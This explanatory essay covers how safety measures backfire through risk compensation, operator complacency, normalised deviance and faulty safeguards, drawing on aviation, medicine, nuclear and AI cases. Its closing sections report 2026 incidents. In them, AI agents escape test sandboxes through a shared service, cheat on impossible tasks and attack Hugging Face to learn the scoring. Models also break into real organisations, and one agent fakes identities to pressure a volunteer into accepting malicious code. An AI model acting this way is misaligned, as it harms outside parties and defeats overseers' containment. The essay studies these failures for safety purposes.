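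After another agent got around restrictions on its internet access in September, OpenAI announced a further pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026), the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its permissions.

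So competition had not made restraint impossible, at least for a few weeks. Some leaders of AI companies had said earlier in the year that they would like to go slower if others did too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it and said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. In the paper's model, which treats stopping as permanent, firms can coordinate more easily if each sees immediately when the other stops. If there is a delay, each would rather wait for the other to stop first, and if the delay is long enough, they may never stop.

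The pauses suggest that the conditions for risk compensation are present, even though the companies became more careful. A company that slows down when it sees danger will probably speed up when the danger seems to have passed. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, so in this case better safeguards lead directly to more development.

The safeguards could still reduce the number of incidents, depending on what OpenAI would have done without them. Suppose the agents would cause ten serious incidents a year without new safeguards and two with them. If OpenAI would have restarted the agents after a month anyway, the safeguards prevent eight incidents a year. If it would have stayed paused until the safeguards were ready, they lead to two additional incidents a year, which the company would have to justify by the AI's benefits.

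## Complacency in operators and organisations

People can also lose part of a safety measure's benefit unintentionally, through complacency. Someone who drives faster because his brakes are good usually knows it, but a driver whose car steers itself may gradually stop watching the road while believing he is still paying attention. Skills fade in a similar way, so a person who hasn't parked by hand for five years will probably do it badly. Fines and bonuses work less well on lapses that people don't notice in themselves than on deliberate choices.

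Suppose a machine makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 10,000 operations and its supervisor catches 90% of them, so ten mistakes per million operations get through. Engineers then make the machine ten times more reliable, which would leave one per million if the supervisor still caught 90%. But if mistakes are now so rare that the supervisor catches only 20%, eight get through, and complacency has offset 78% of the expected gain. Complacency can't make things worse than before in this case, because only ten would get through even if the supervisor caught none. If the engineers had only halved the mistake rate, the same loss of attention would let through forty per million, four times as many as before the improvement.

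### The work that automation leaves for people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this is hard to avoid. Designers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable. They leave the operators the tasks they couldn't automate, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. The operators therefore get the hardest part of the job and lose the daily practice that would prepare them for it.

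An experienced operator can bring a chemical process to a new temperature smoothly, but one who is out of practice overshoots, overcorrects, and then can't tell whether a fault or the corrections are causing the swings. These mistakes come at a bad time, because people have to take over only when something has already gone wrong. They also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but operators who take over in an emergency don't have that time.

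Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until they no longer can. Bainbridge describes the operator's job as "very boring but very responsible", and concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training.

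In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. Many people blamed the pilots. The researcher Madeleine Elish, quoted by Kroll and colleagues, explains that the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame.

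### Attention and competing tasks

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't remove it. They also reviewed automation bias, in which people follow a computer's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the computer didn't flag it. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals.

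In an experiment that Parasuraman published with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. The volunteers caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the faults. So the volunteers could spot the faults, but those with other tasks had moved their attention to work that seemed to need it more.

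### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her movement and began predicting her path again. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

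The software detected the imminent crash 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, so that the two systems would not interfere with each other.

The remaining safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But it also blamed Uber for doing too little about complacency. A few months earlier, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings of its operators at work.

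Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Kroll and colleagues call her a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. The term seems partly right for her. She may have taken the risk because the car had driven itself well on other nights, but she chose to look at her phone, so complacency doesn't explain everything she did. Still, Uber knew that operators would sit in these cars for hours with almost nothing to do, and it relied on their attention anyway.

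### Why people ignore true alarms

An alarm can tell people when to pay attention, provided they believe it. Suppose a detector makes 10,000 checks, one of which involves a real fault. It always catches a real fault, but it also sounds in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. It will then produce one true alarm and about 100 false ones:

**chance that an alarm is true = 1 / (1 + 9,999 × 0.01) ≈ 1 in 101**

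A technician who spends five minutes on each alarm will work for more than eight hours, on average, to find one fault. After 100 alarms, there is still a 37% chance that none was true. This happens even though the detector is right in 99% of checks, because real faults are much rarer than false alarms. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of checks would raise the chance that an alarm is true to about 1 in 11.

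Ignoring the alarm could be a bad policy even though it would be right 100 times out of 101. If answering an alarm costs £5 and missing a fault costs £10,000, each ignored alarm costs about £99 on average. But the technician experiences wasted trips every day and a missed fault perhaps once in a career.

Hospitals have a large problem with false and unnecessary alarms. Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the monitors of 461 intensive-care patients in San Francisco over 31 days in 2013. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. Of the roughly 12,700 irregular-heartbeat alarms the researchers examined, 89% were false. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues later filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly the more unnecessary alarms they had heard in the previous two hours. Busy shifts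 may account for some of that delay. Between 2009 and mid-2012, American hospitals reported 80 alarm-related deaths to the Joint Commission, which accredits them. Reporting was voluntary, so the real number is probably higher.

### Whether doctors lose their skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had worked with such a system performed without it.

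Four Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021, as part of a randomised trial that switched the system on or off by date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The nineteen doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when it was off, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

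The study had no comparison group of clinics that never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed, or their new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the effect, but the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

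In the same study, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the AI on, which was also lower than before the AI arrived, though that difference could have been due to chance. Unless the AI was useless, this suggests that something else lowered detection whether or not the AI was on, which makes a purely AI-related explanation less likely. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per patient hardly changed.

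"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word. The doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and it would be surprising if they lost much skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less focused and less motivated without it, and they cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI assistance. Doctors could probably recover lost attention faster than lost skill. However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets their results as evidence that doctors learn from working with AI. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to periods with and without AI could help settle the question.

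### Normalisation of deviance

A whole organisation can also stop noticing danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA before the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. She called it the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from what they originally considered safe because nothing bad has happened yet.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the Shuttle's booster rockets. The designers intended that hot gas would never damage them, but it did on the second flight, in 1981. Engineers ran tests, calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When it happened again, they could also cite the earlier successful flight as evidence. By 1985 they expected some damage, and they treated it as a concern only when it was worse than before. In Vaughan's account,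 they followed NASA's procedures at each step and nobody decided to gamble with the crew, but each decision became the starting point for the next.

The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous flight. The forecast was far colder. NASA managers challenged them to justify this limit, and they struggled, because O-rings had been damaged on a warm day too. They had compared only the flights with damage, but the commission that investigated the disaster later also looked at the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with only three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

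Kroll and colleagues put more weight on the pressures at NASA and the contractor that kept the engineers' warnings from stopping the launch. The two explanations are compatible. Managers wanted to launch, and because years of damage had caused no harm, the engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe, whereas NASA would normally have required proof that it was safe.

Vaughan's account explains how each step can look reasonable, but not why the steps so often lead towards danger. In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered an explanation. He described an organisation as working within three boundaries: one where it goes bankrupt, one where its staff can't cope with the work, and one where it has an accident. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do the job to avoid exhaustion. Both tend to move the organisation towards an accident. People see the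 budget and feel tired every week, but they usually can't tell how close they are to an accident.

Chernobyl shows the effect of production pressure. As Kroll and colleagues recount, the plant delayed a safety test for many hours to keep supplying power to factories that had quotas to meet. As a result, a late shift that didn't recognise the danger ran the test.

Drift is easy to find after an accident, because every organisation takes shortcuts. The idea is more useful if somebody measures drift beforehand, for example by counting the inspections a company waives each month. If the number keeps rising and nobody can explain why the inspections have become less necessary, the company is probably drifting.

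### People who supervise agents

*AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to office workers who monitor AI agents. Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, so their users spend much of the day approving requests. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of these requests.

That figure alone doesn't show that people approve by habit, since most of the requests may deserve approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has more informative data. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have moved from checking every step to watching the overall direction, which could be a better use of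 their attention. Or they may trust the agent too much and interrupt it mainly when it gets their instructions wrong, which is easier to notice than a security problem.

More warnings might not help. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged problems such as flattery and invented facts. After two weeks, nearly all the users said they were more aware of the risks, but the researchers found no clear change in the users' behaviour. They also note that people get used to repeated warnings and pay less attention to them.

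Developers can become used to small violations, much as NASA's engineers did. The security researcher Johann Rehberger makes this comparison in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). Companies know that hidden text on a web page can trick an AI agent into following an attacker's instructions, yet they give agents increasing access because no disaster has followed. Cheap technology can make violations easier. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that low cloud computing prices had let developers bypass company procedures, which could make systems less dependable.

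A team that has seen an agent exceed its permissions twenty times without harm may conclude too soon that such violations are harmless. Even if one violation in seven did harm, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no harm in twenty. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can react strongly to an incident, but a break-in at another company is hard to get used to. Teams are more likely to normalise violations that they see every day and that hurt nobody.

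### Hazard analyses that AI drafts

Safety engineers also use AI now, sometimes to draft a hazard analysis. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that this narrows the range of hazards they consider. For a robot that cares for elderly people, the AI might list collisions and mechanical failures but leave out what someone with dementia could do when the robot sounds a warning. An engineer who starts from that list may never think of it either. The engineer also spends time checking the AI's hazards instead of searching for others, and doubts any hazard the AI didn't find. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes allow less time for the analysis.

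Siddique puts illustrative numbers on these effects. An engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards, and the AI finds 65%. The AI's framing leaves 80% of the remaining hazards in view, checking leaves 30% of the engineer's effort for new ones, the engineer keeps 70% of the findings that the AI lacked, and managers allow 60% of the usual time. Multiplied together, these leave about a tenth of the engineer's normal ability:

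**0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) × 0.85 ≈ 0.68**

In the model, the engineer and the AI together find 68% of the hazards, fewer than the engineer would have found alone. If the engineer finishes an analysis first and then asks the AI what is missing, they find 90%.

Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured these numbers in real safety work. The 30% matters most, and it assumes that an engineer who spends 30% as much effort finds only 30% as many hazards, although people usually find the obvious ones first. Under the same assumptions, starting from the AI's draft does no harm only if the AI can find about 84% of the hazards alone, almost as many as the engineer. (Siddique gives 74%, but the paper's formula gives 84%.) A third workflow, in which people and the AI work separately and then combine their lists, scores 88%, but Siddique gives it three engineers and the AI-first workflow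 only one. With three reviewers, the AI-first workflow would reach about 73%.

Experiments in other fields give the argument some support. Siddique cites a study of 758 consultants in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks that were beyond the AI. On the other side, Radpour cites a medical study in which diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% when an AI checked doctors' work, and points out that an AI doesn't get tired or grow used to small violations over months of routine. Siddique's main recommendation is to let people think before they see the AI's answer. This takes little effort and is consistent with both results.

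### When checking less is reasonable

People should check a more reliable machine less often. The psychologist Neville Moray argued that missing a fault doesn't prove complacency. To judge whether someone was complacent, an observer has to compare how often they checked with how often they should have.

Suppose each check costs *c*, faults occur at a rate of *λ* per hour, and an unnoticed fault costs *h* per hour. With a check every *T* hours, a fault goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average. The total cost per hour is *c*/*T* + *λhT*/2, which is lowest when:

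**T = √(2c / λh)**

If a check costs £4, a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, and an unnoticed fault costs £50 an hour, the best interval between checks is about 13 hours. If the machine becomes a hundred times more reliable, the best interval is ten times as long, about 126 hours. Each fault goes unnoticed for longer, but the total cost still falls by 90%.

This is a good defence of someone who inspects a pump once a week, but not of relying on a person to watch a test car. In Tempe, a check every few minutes would have been useless because the whole emergency lasted less than six seconds. The calculation also assumes that people know how reliable the machine is. An agent may change with a software update, and a user who has learned to trust the old version has no reason to start checking again. And if the person who checks isn't the one who suffers from a missed fault, the best interval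 for each may be very different.

### Remedies

One remedy is to make faults less rare by planting some. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they missed them. This could work because people miss more objects when those objects are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching pictures for an object missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A developer could plant requests that an agent's user ought to refuse, and block the requested actions if the user approves them. This would also measure how much of the 93% approval rate is due to habit.

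The planted faults have to be recognisable as tests afterwards. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She cites a study in which people with a computer's help performed worse, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Regular manual practice also has some support. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman and two colleagues gave volunteers back manual control of an automated task for ten minutes in the middle of a session. Afterwards, these volunteers caught more of the automatic system's failures than those who had only watched it. However, this was a laboratory task, and practising on a real plant or aircraft has its own risks.

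Letting people experience failures in training has had mixed results. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues found in 2008 that people who had seen a diagnostic aid make mistakes during training later checked its advice more carefully, but some still followed it when it was wrong. Hollnagel and Dekker argue in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (2024) that training, procedures and better design can worsen the problems they are meant to solve, just as automation can. Operators who have a procedure for every emergency, for example, may get less practice in thinking for themselves.

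Organisations need other remedies, because practice and planted faults don't stop managers from accepting a known danger. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing someone to argue against a decision had little effect when the disagreement wasn't genuine. They think agreeing in advance to treat a certain warning as decisive matters more. If NASA had decided in 1981 how much O-ring damage would ground the Shuttle, the engineers might not have had to win the argument the night before a launch.

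## Safeguards and safety tests that cause accidents

Risk compensation and complacency work by changing how people behave. A safeguard can also cause an accident directly, because it is one more part that can break, act at the wrong moment or get in someone's way. A safety test can cause an accident too if running it makes the system less safe than usual.

### A loose plate at Fermi 1

Fermi 1 was an experimental nuclear reactor near Detroit, cooled by liquid sodium. Its designers worried that melted fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and start a new chain reaction, so they put a cone there to spread it out. Late in the project, government safety advisers persuaded them to cover the cone with zirconium plates. In October 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the flow of sodium, and some of the fuel melted. The accident injured nobody, but the reactor stayed shut for almost four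 years.

One of the plates installed to limit the harm from a meltdown caused one. A device like this can increase expected harm even if it works perfectly in an emergency. For example, if it halves the harm from a meltdown but raises the yearly chance of one from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, expected harm rises by half. Designers can easily miss this because they usually judge such a device by imagining that the accident has already started.

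### False readings on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the sensor gave false readings soon after take-off. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

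The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing cited the record of a military tanker to regulators, but the tanker's version of MCAS compared two sensors. Boeing eventually changed MCAS so that it compared both sensors and could not act repeatedly.

An automatic protection can fail by doing nothing in an emergency or by acting when there is no emergency, and reducing one kind of failure often increases the other. Suppose each sensor misses 1 in 100 real emergencies and gives a false reading on 1 in 1,000 ordinary flights, and the sensors fail independently:

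| The system acts when | Emergencies missed | False actions |
|---|---|---|
| its only sensor signals danger | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 flights |
| either of two sensors does | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 flights |
| both of two sensors do | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 flights |
| any two of three sensors do | about 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 330,000 flights |

If only one flight in 100,000 has a real emergency, a system that needs both sensors to agree will miss an emergency on one flight in five million. That drawback is small compared with the benefit of making false actions a thousand times rarer. Using three sensors reduces both kinds of failure compared with using one, but adds expense and maintenance.

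### The Germanwings cockpit door

After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that attackers could not break down. On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. His copilot locked him out and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. In 2013, the captain of a Mozambican airliner had locked out his copilot and crashed the plane in Namibia, killing 33 people.

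The crew had an emergency code to open the cockpit door in case both pilots fainted. A pilot inside could block the code, because otherwise a hijacker could get in by forcing a flight attendant to reveal it. The designers had assumed that whoever was in the cockpit would not be the danger.

The doors may still have saved more lives than the 183 lost, since nobody knows how many hijackings, if any, they prevented. Nearly 3,000 people died on 11 September, so preventing even one attack on that scale would have saved far more people than died in these crashes.

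After the Germanwings crash, European regulators recommended keeping two people in the cockpit at all times. They later let airlines decide, and German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. Some pilots had objected that the rule gave more people access to the cockpit and kept the door open longer.

### The test at Chernobyl

If a reactor at Chernobyl lost its outside electricity supply, the cooling pumps would have too little power for about a minute, until the diesel generators reached full speed. Engineers hoped the still-spinning turbine could power the pumps in the meantime. Earlier tests had not worked, and the plant tried again on 26 April 1986.

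During the test, the operators let the reactor's power fall far below the planned level, then withdrew most of the control rods to raise it. They had also disabled several automatic protections, including one that would have shut down the reactor as the test began, so that they could repeat the test if necessary. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the flaw in the control rods briefly increased the power, and the reactor exploded. Two workers died that night, and 28 more workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within months.

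A 1992 report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency attributed the Chernobyl accident more to the reactor's design, and less to the operators, than their first report had. The reactor could probably have survived the test with better control rods, but the test put it in a state in which the flaw in its rods was especially dangerous. Tests of emergency equipment generally have this problem, because a realistic test has to reproduce some of the conditions of an emergency.

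### What redundancy buys

The usual protection against a faulty safeguard is to add another one. Two independent barriers that each fail once in 100 demands will fail together only once in 10,000. But some events disable both, as when a tsunami in 2011 knocked out nearly all the emergency generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. If *p* is the chance that each barrier fails and *β* is the share of its failures that have a common cause, then:

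**chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²**

If two barriers each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and 10% of failures have a common cause that disables both, the chance of losing both to a common cause is 1 in 1,000. The chance that both fail independently is about 1 in 12,000. The total is about 1 in 925, roughly ten times the 1 in 10,000 chance if all failures were independent.

Adding more barriers of the same kind hardly helps. A third would reduce the chance of all of them failing together only from 1 in 925 to about 1 in 1,000, whereas simply multiplying the three failure rates would give one in a million. Reducing the share of failures with a common cause from 10% to 1% would reduce the original pair's chance of failing together to about 1 in 5,000. Moving the second pump to higher ground might therefore be a better use of money than buying a third.

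Extra barriers can also make each other less effective. In 2004, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards to a nuclear site could make it less secure, because each guard may do less when others are there, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. Suppose one guard stops 90% of intruders. If adding a second guard lowers each guard's rate to 70%, the two will together stop 91%. If it lowers each rate to 60%, they will together stop 84%, which is less than the first guard stopped alone.

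Guards can also be a threat. If one guard in 1,000 would help a thief, a site with ten guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one who would. Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi was under heavy protection in 1984 when two of her bodyguards shot her.

### Whether accidents are normal

Sagan had come to this subject through a wider dispute about whether safeguards can ever make some systems safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex, in his sense, if its parts interact in ways that its operators can't foresee or quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack. A university is complex, but there is usually time to fix a mistake in the timetable before it causes other problems. A nuclear power station is both, so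 small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody expected and spread before anyone understands them.

Perrow argued that extra safeguards can't remove these accidents because they add more parts that can interact. Managers also face a dilemma. People on the spot need to be free to improvise when unexpected problems arise, but a tightly coupled system leaves no time for discussion and so needs strict central control. Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

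Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin replied by studying organisations that had few accidents despite dangerous work. On an American aircraft carrier, young and often inexperienced crews land jets about a minute apart on a moving deck. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks and leaders who put safety first. They also found that officers gave the orders in routine work, but even a junior sailor who spotted a problem could stop a landing. The same crew could therefore be centralised at one moment and decentralised the next, which is a good answer to Perrow's dilemma. But an organisation that has to prevent a single catastrophe gets much less practice than carrier crews, who land thousands of aircraft a year and can learn from many small mistakes.

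Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected this to be a hard case for Perrow's theory, since the armed forces had money, discipline and a strong reason to be careful, and no accidental nuclear war had happened. But he found many near misses, several of which began with a safeguard.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and raised the sabotage alarm, which also went off at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Days later, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida, because operators were running a test tape of such an attack just as a satellite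 came over the horizon.

The clearest case involved redundancy. In 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs was circling near the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that its crew could tell commanders whether a loss of contact with the base meant an attack or only broken equipment. The bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away. If it had hit the base, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the aircraft at once, as they expected to in a Soviet attack.

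Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better, and that officials had often hidden mistakes instead of learning from them. A defender of the high-reliability school can reply that redundancy worked as intended, because other safeguards or alert people stopped every one of these incidents. The record is not enough to settle this disagreement. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons since 1949 without an accidental war, but by the rule of three, those 77 years show only that the chance of one is probably below about 4% a year.

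Part of the disagreement is about what "unavoidable" means. Airliners are complex and tightly coupled, yet the rate of fatal accidents per flight has fallen greatly since the 1970s. Perrow may be right that engineers can't reduce the risk to zero, but for most purposes it matters more whether they can make accidents ten or a hundred times rarer.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Testing whether an AI agent could be a dangerous hacker has the same problem as the test at Chernobyl. To measure what the agent can do, testers often switch off the filters that would normally stop it and rely on other safeguards to contain it. In 2026, several such tests harmed outsiders.

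In July, OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well agents can exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the tests ran without many of the safeguards in the company's public products. Instead, OpenAI relied on a sandbox, a set of isolated virtual computers, to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. But the agents shared an internal service that supplied them with software, and they used it both to exchange messages and to reach the internet, so two barriers that seemed separate had the same weakness.

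OpenAI then let three investigators, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but expected the scoring program to check how they got them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had never included that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

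The impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. METR's findings are limited because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as saying he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

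Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May, a team saw an agent using the message board and also noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test but decided they didn't need to stop it. A week later, the agents overloaded the shared service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar pattern with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed several hospital patients in the 1980s after operators and regulators discounted earlier incidents.

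OpenAI also had software that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be too optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring since learning what happened. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests similarly capable models with tools. It has also tightened the isolation of its tests, begun training models to stop when a task is impossible, and paused some development.

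Perrow's theory fits how agents combined through a service that OpenAI thought of as a source of software. But the system was not tightly coupled, since staff had more than six weeks between the first signs and the break-in. A high-reliability organisation would probably have used that time. Under one of OpenAI's new rules, which resembles the practice on aircraft carriers, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule will work better if most of those alerts are true.

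OpenAI's technical report concludes that each security goal needs several independent controls. An estimate, based on accidental failures, that 10% of a control's failures are shared with the others could be far too low, because agents can search for a weakness the controls have in common.

### Anthropic's three organisations, and a fourth case

The news from OpenAI led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

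The incorrect instructions made the missing barrier more dangerous, because a model told that everything it can reach is simulated has less reason to leave a real company's computers alone. Anthropic's oldest model in these incidents, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it wasn't. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases.

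In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 put malicious software online for about an hour, which ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The research model broke into another company's application. Anthropic was able to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of the incidents, and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its partners. It later disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed because that search left out some tests with internet access (Anthropic, 2026). According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the same partner had built all four test environments. A company that uses one supplier for many tests risks having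 the same mistake in all of them.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that the company has since become most concerned about Mythos 5's reckless behaviour. Both explanations can be true, because either a working barrier or a more careful model would have prevented the harm alone.

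### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models before and after their release. In July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and nobody monitored the runs live. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters to see what the models could do under conditions like those of a human attacker.

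In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so this fraction is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere.

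In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press a volunteer into accepting it. The volunteer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, although the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

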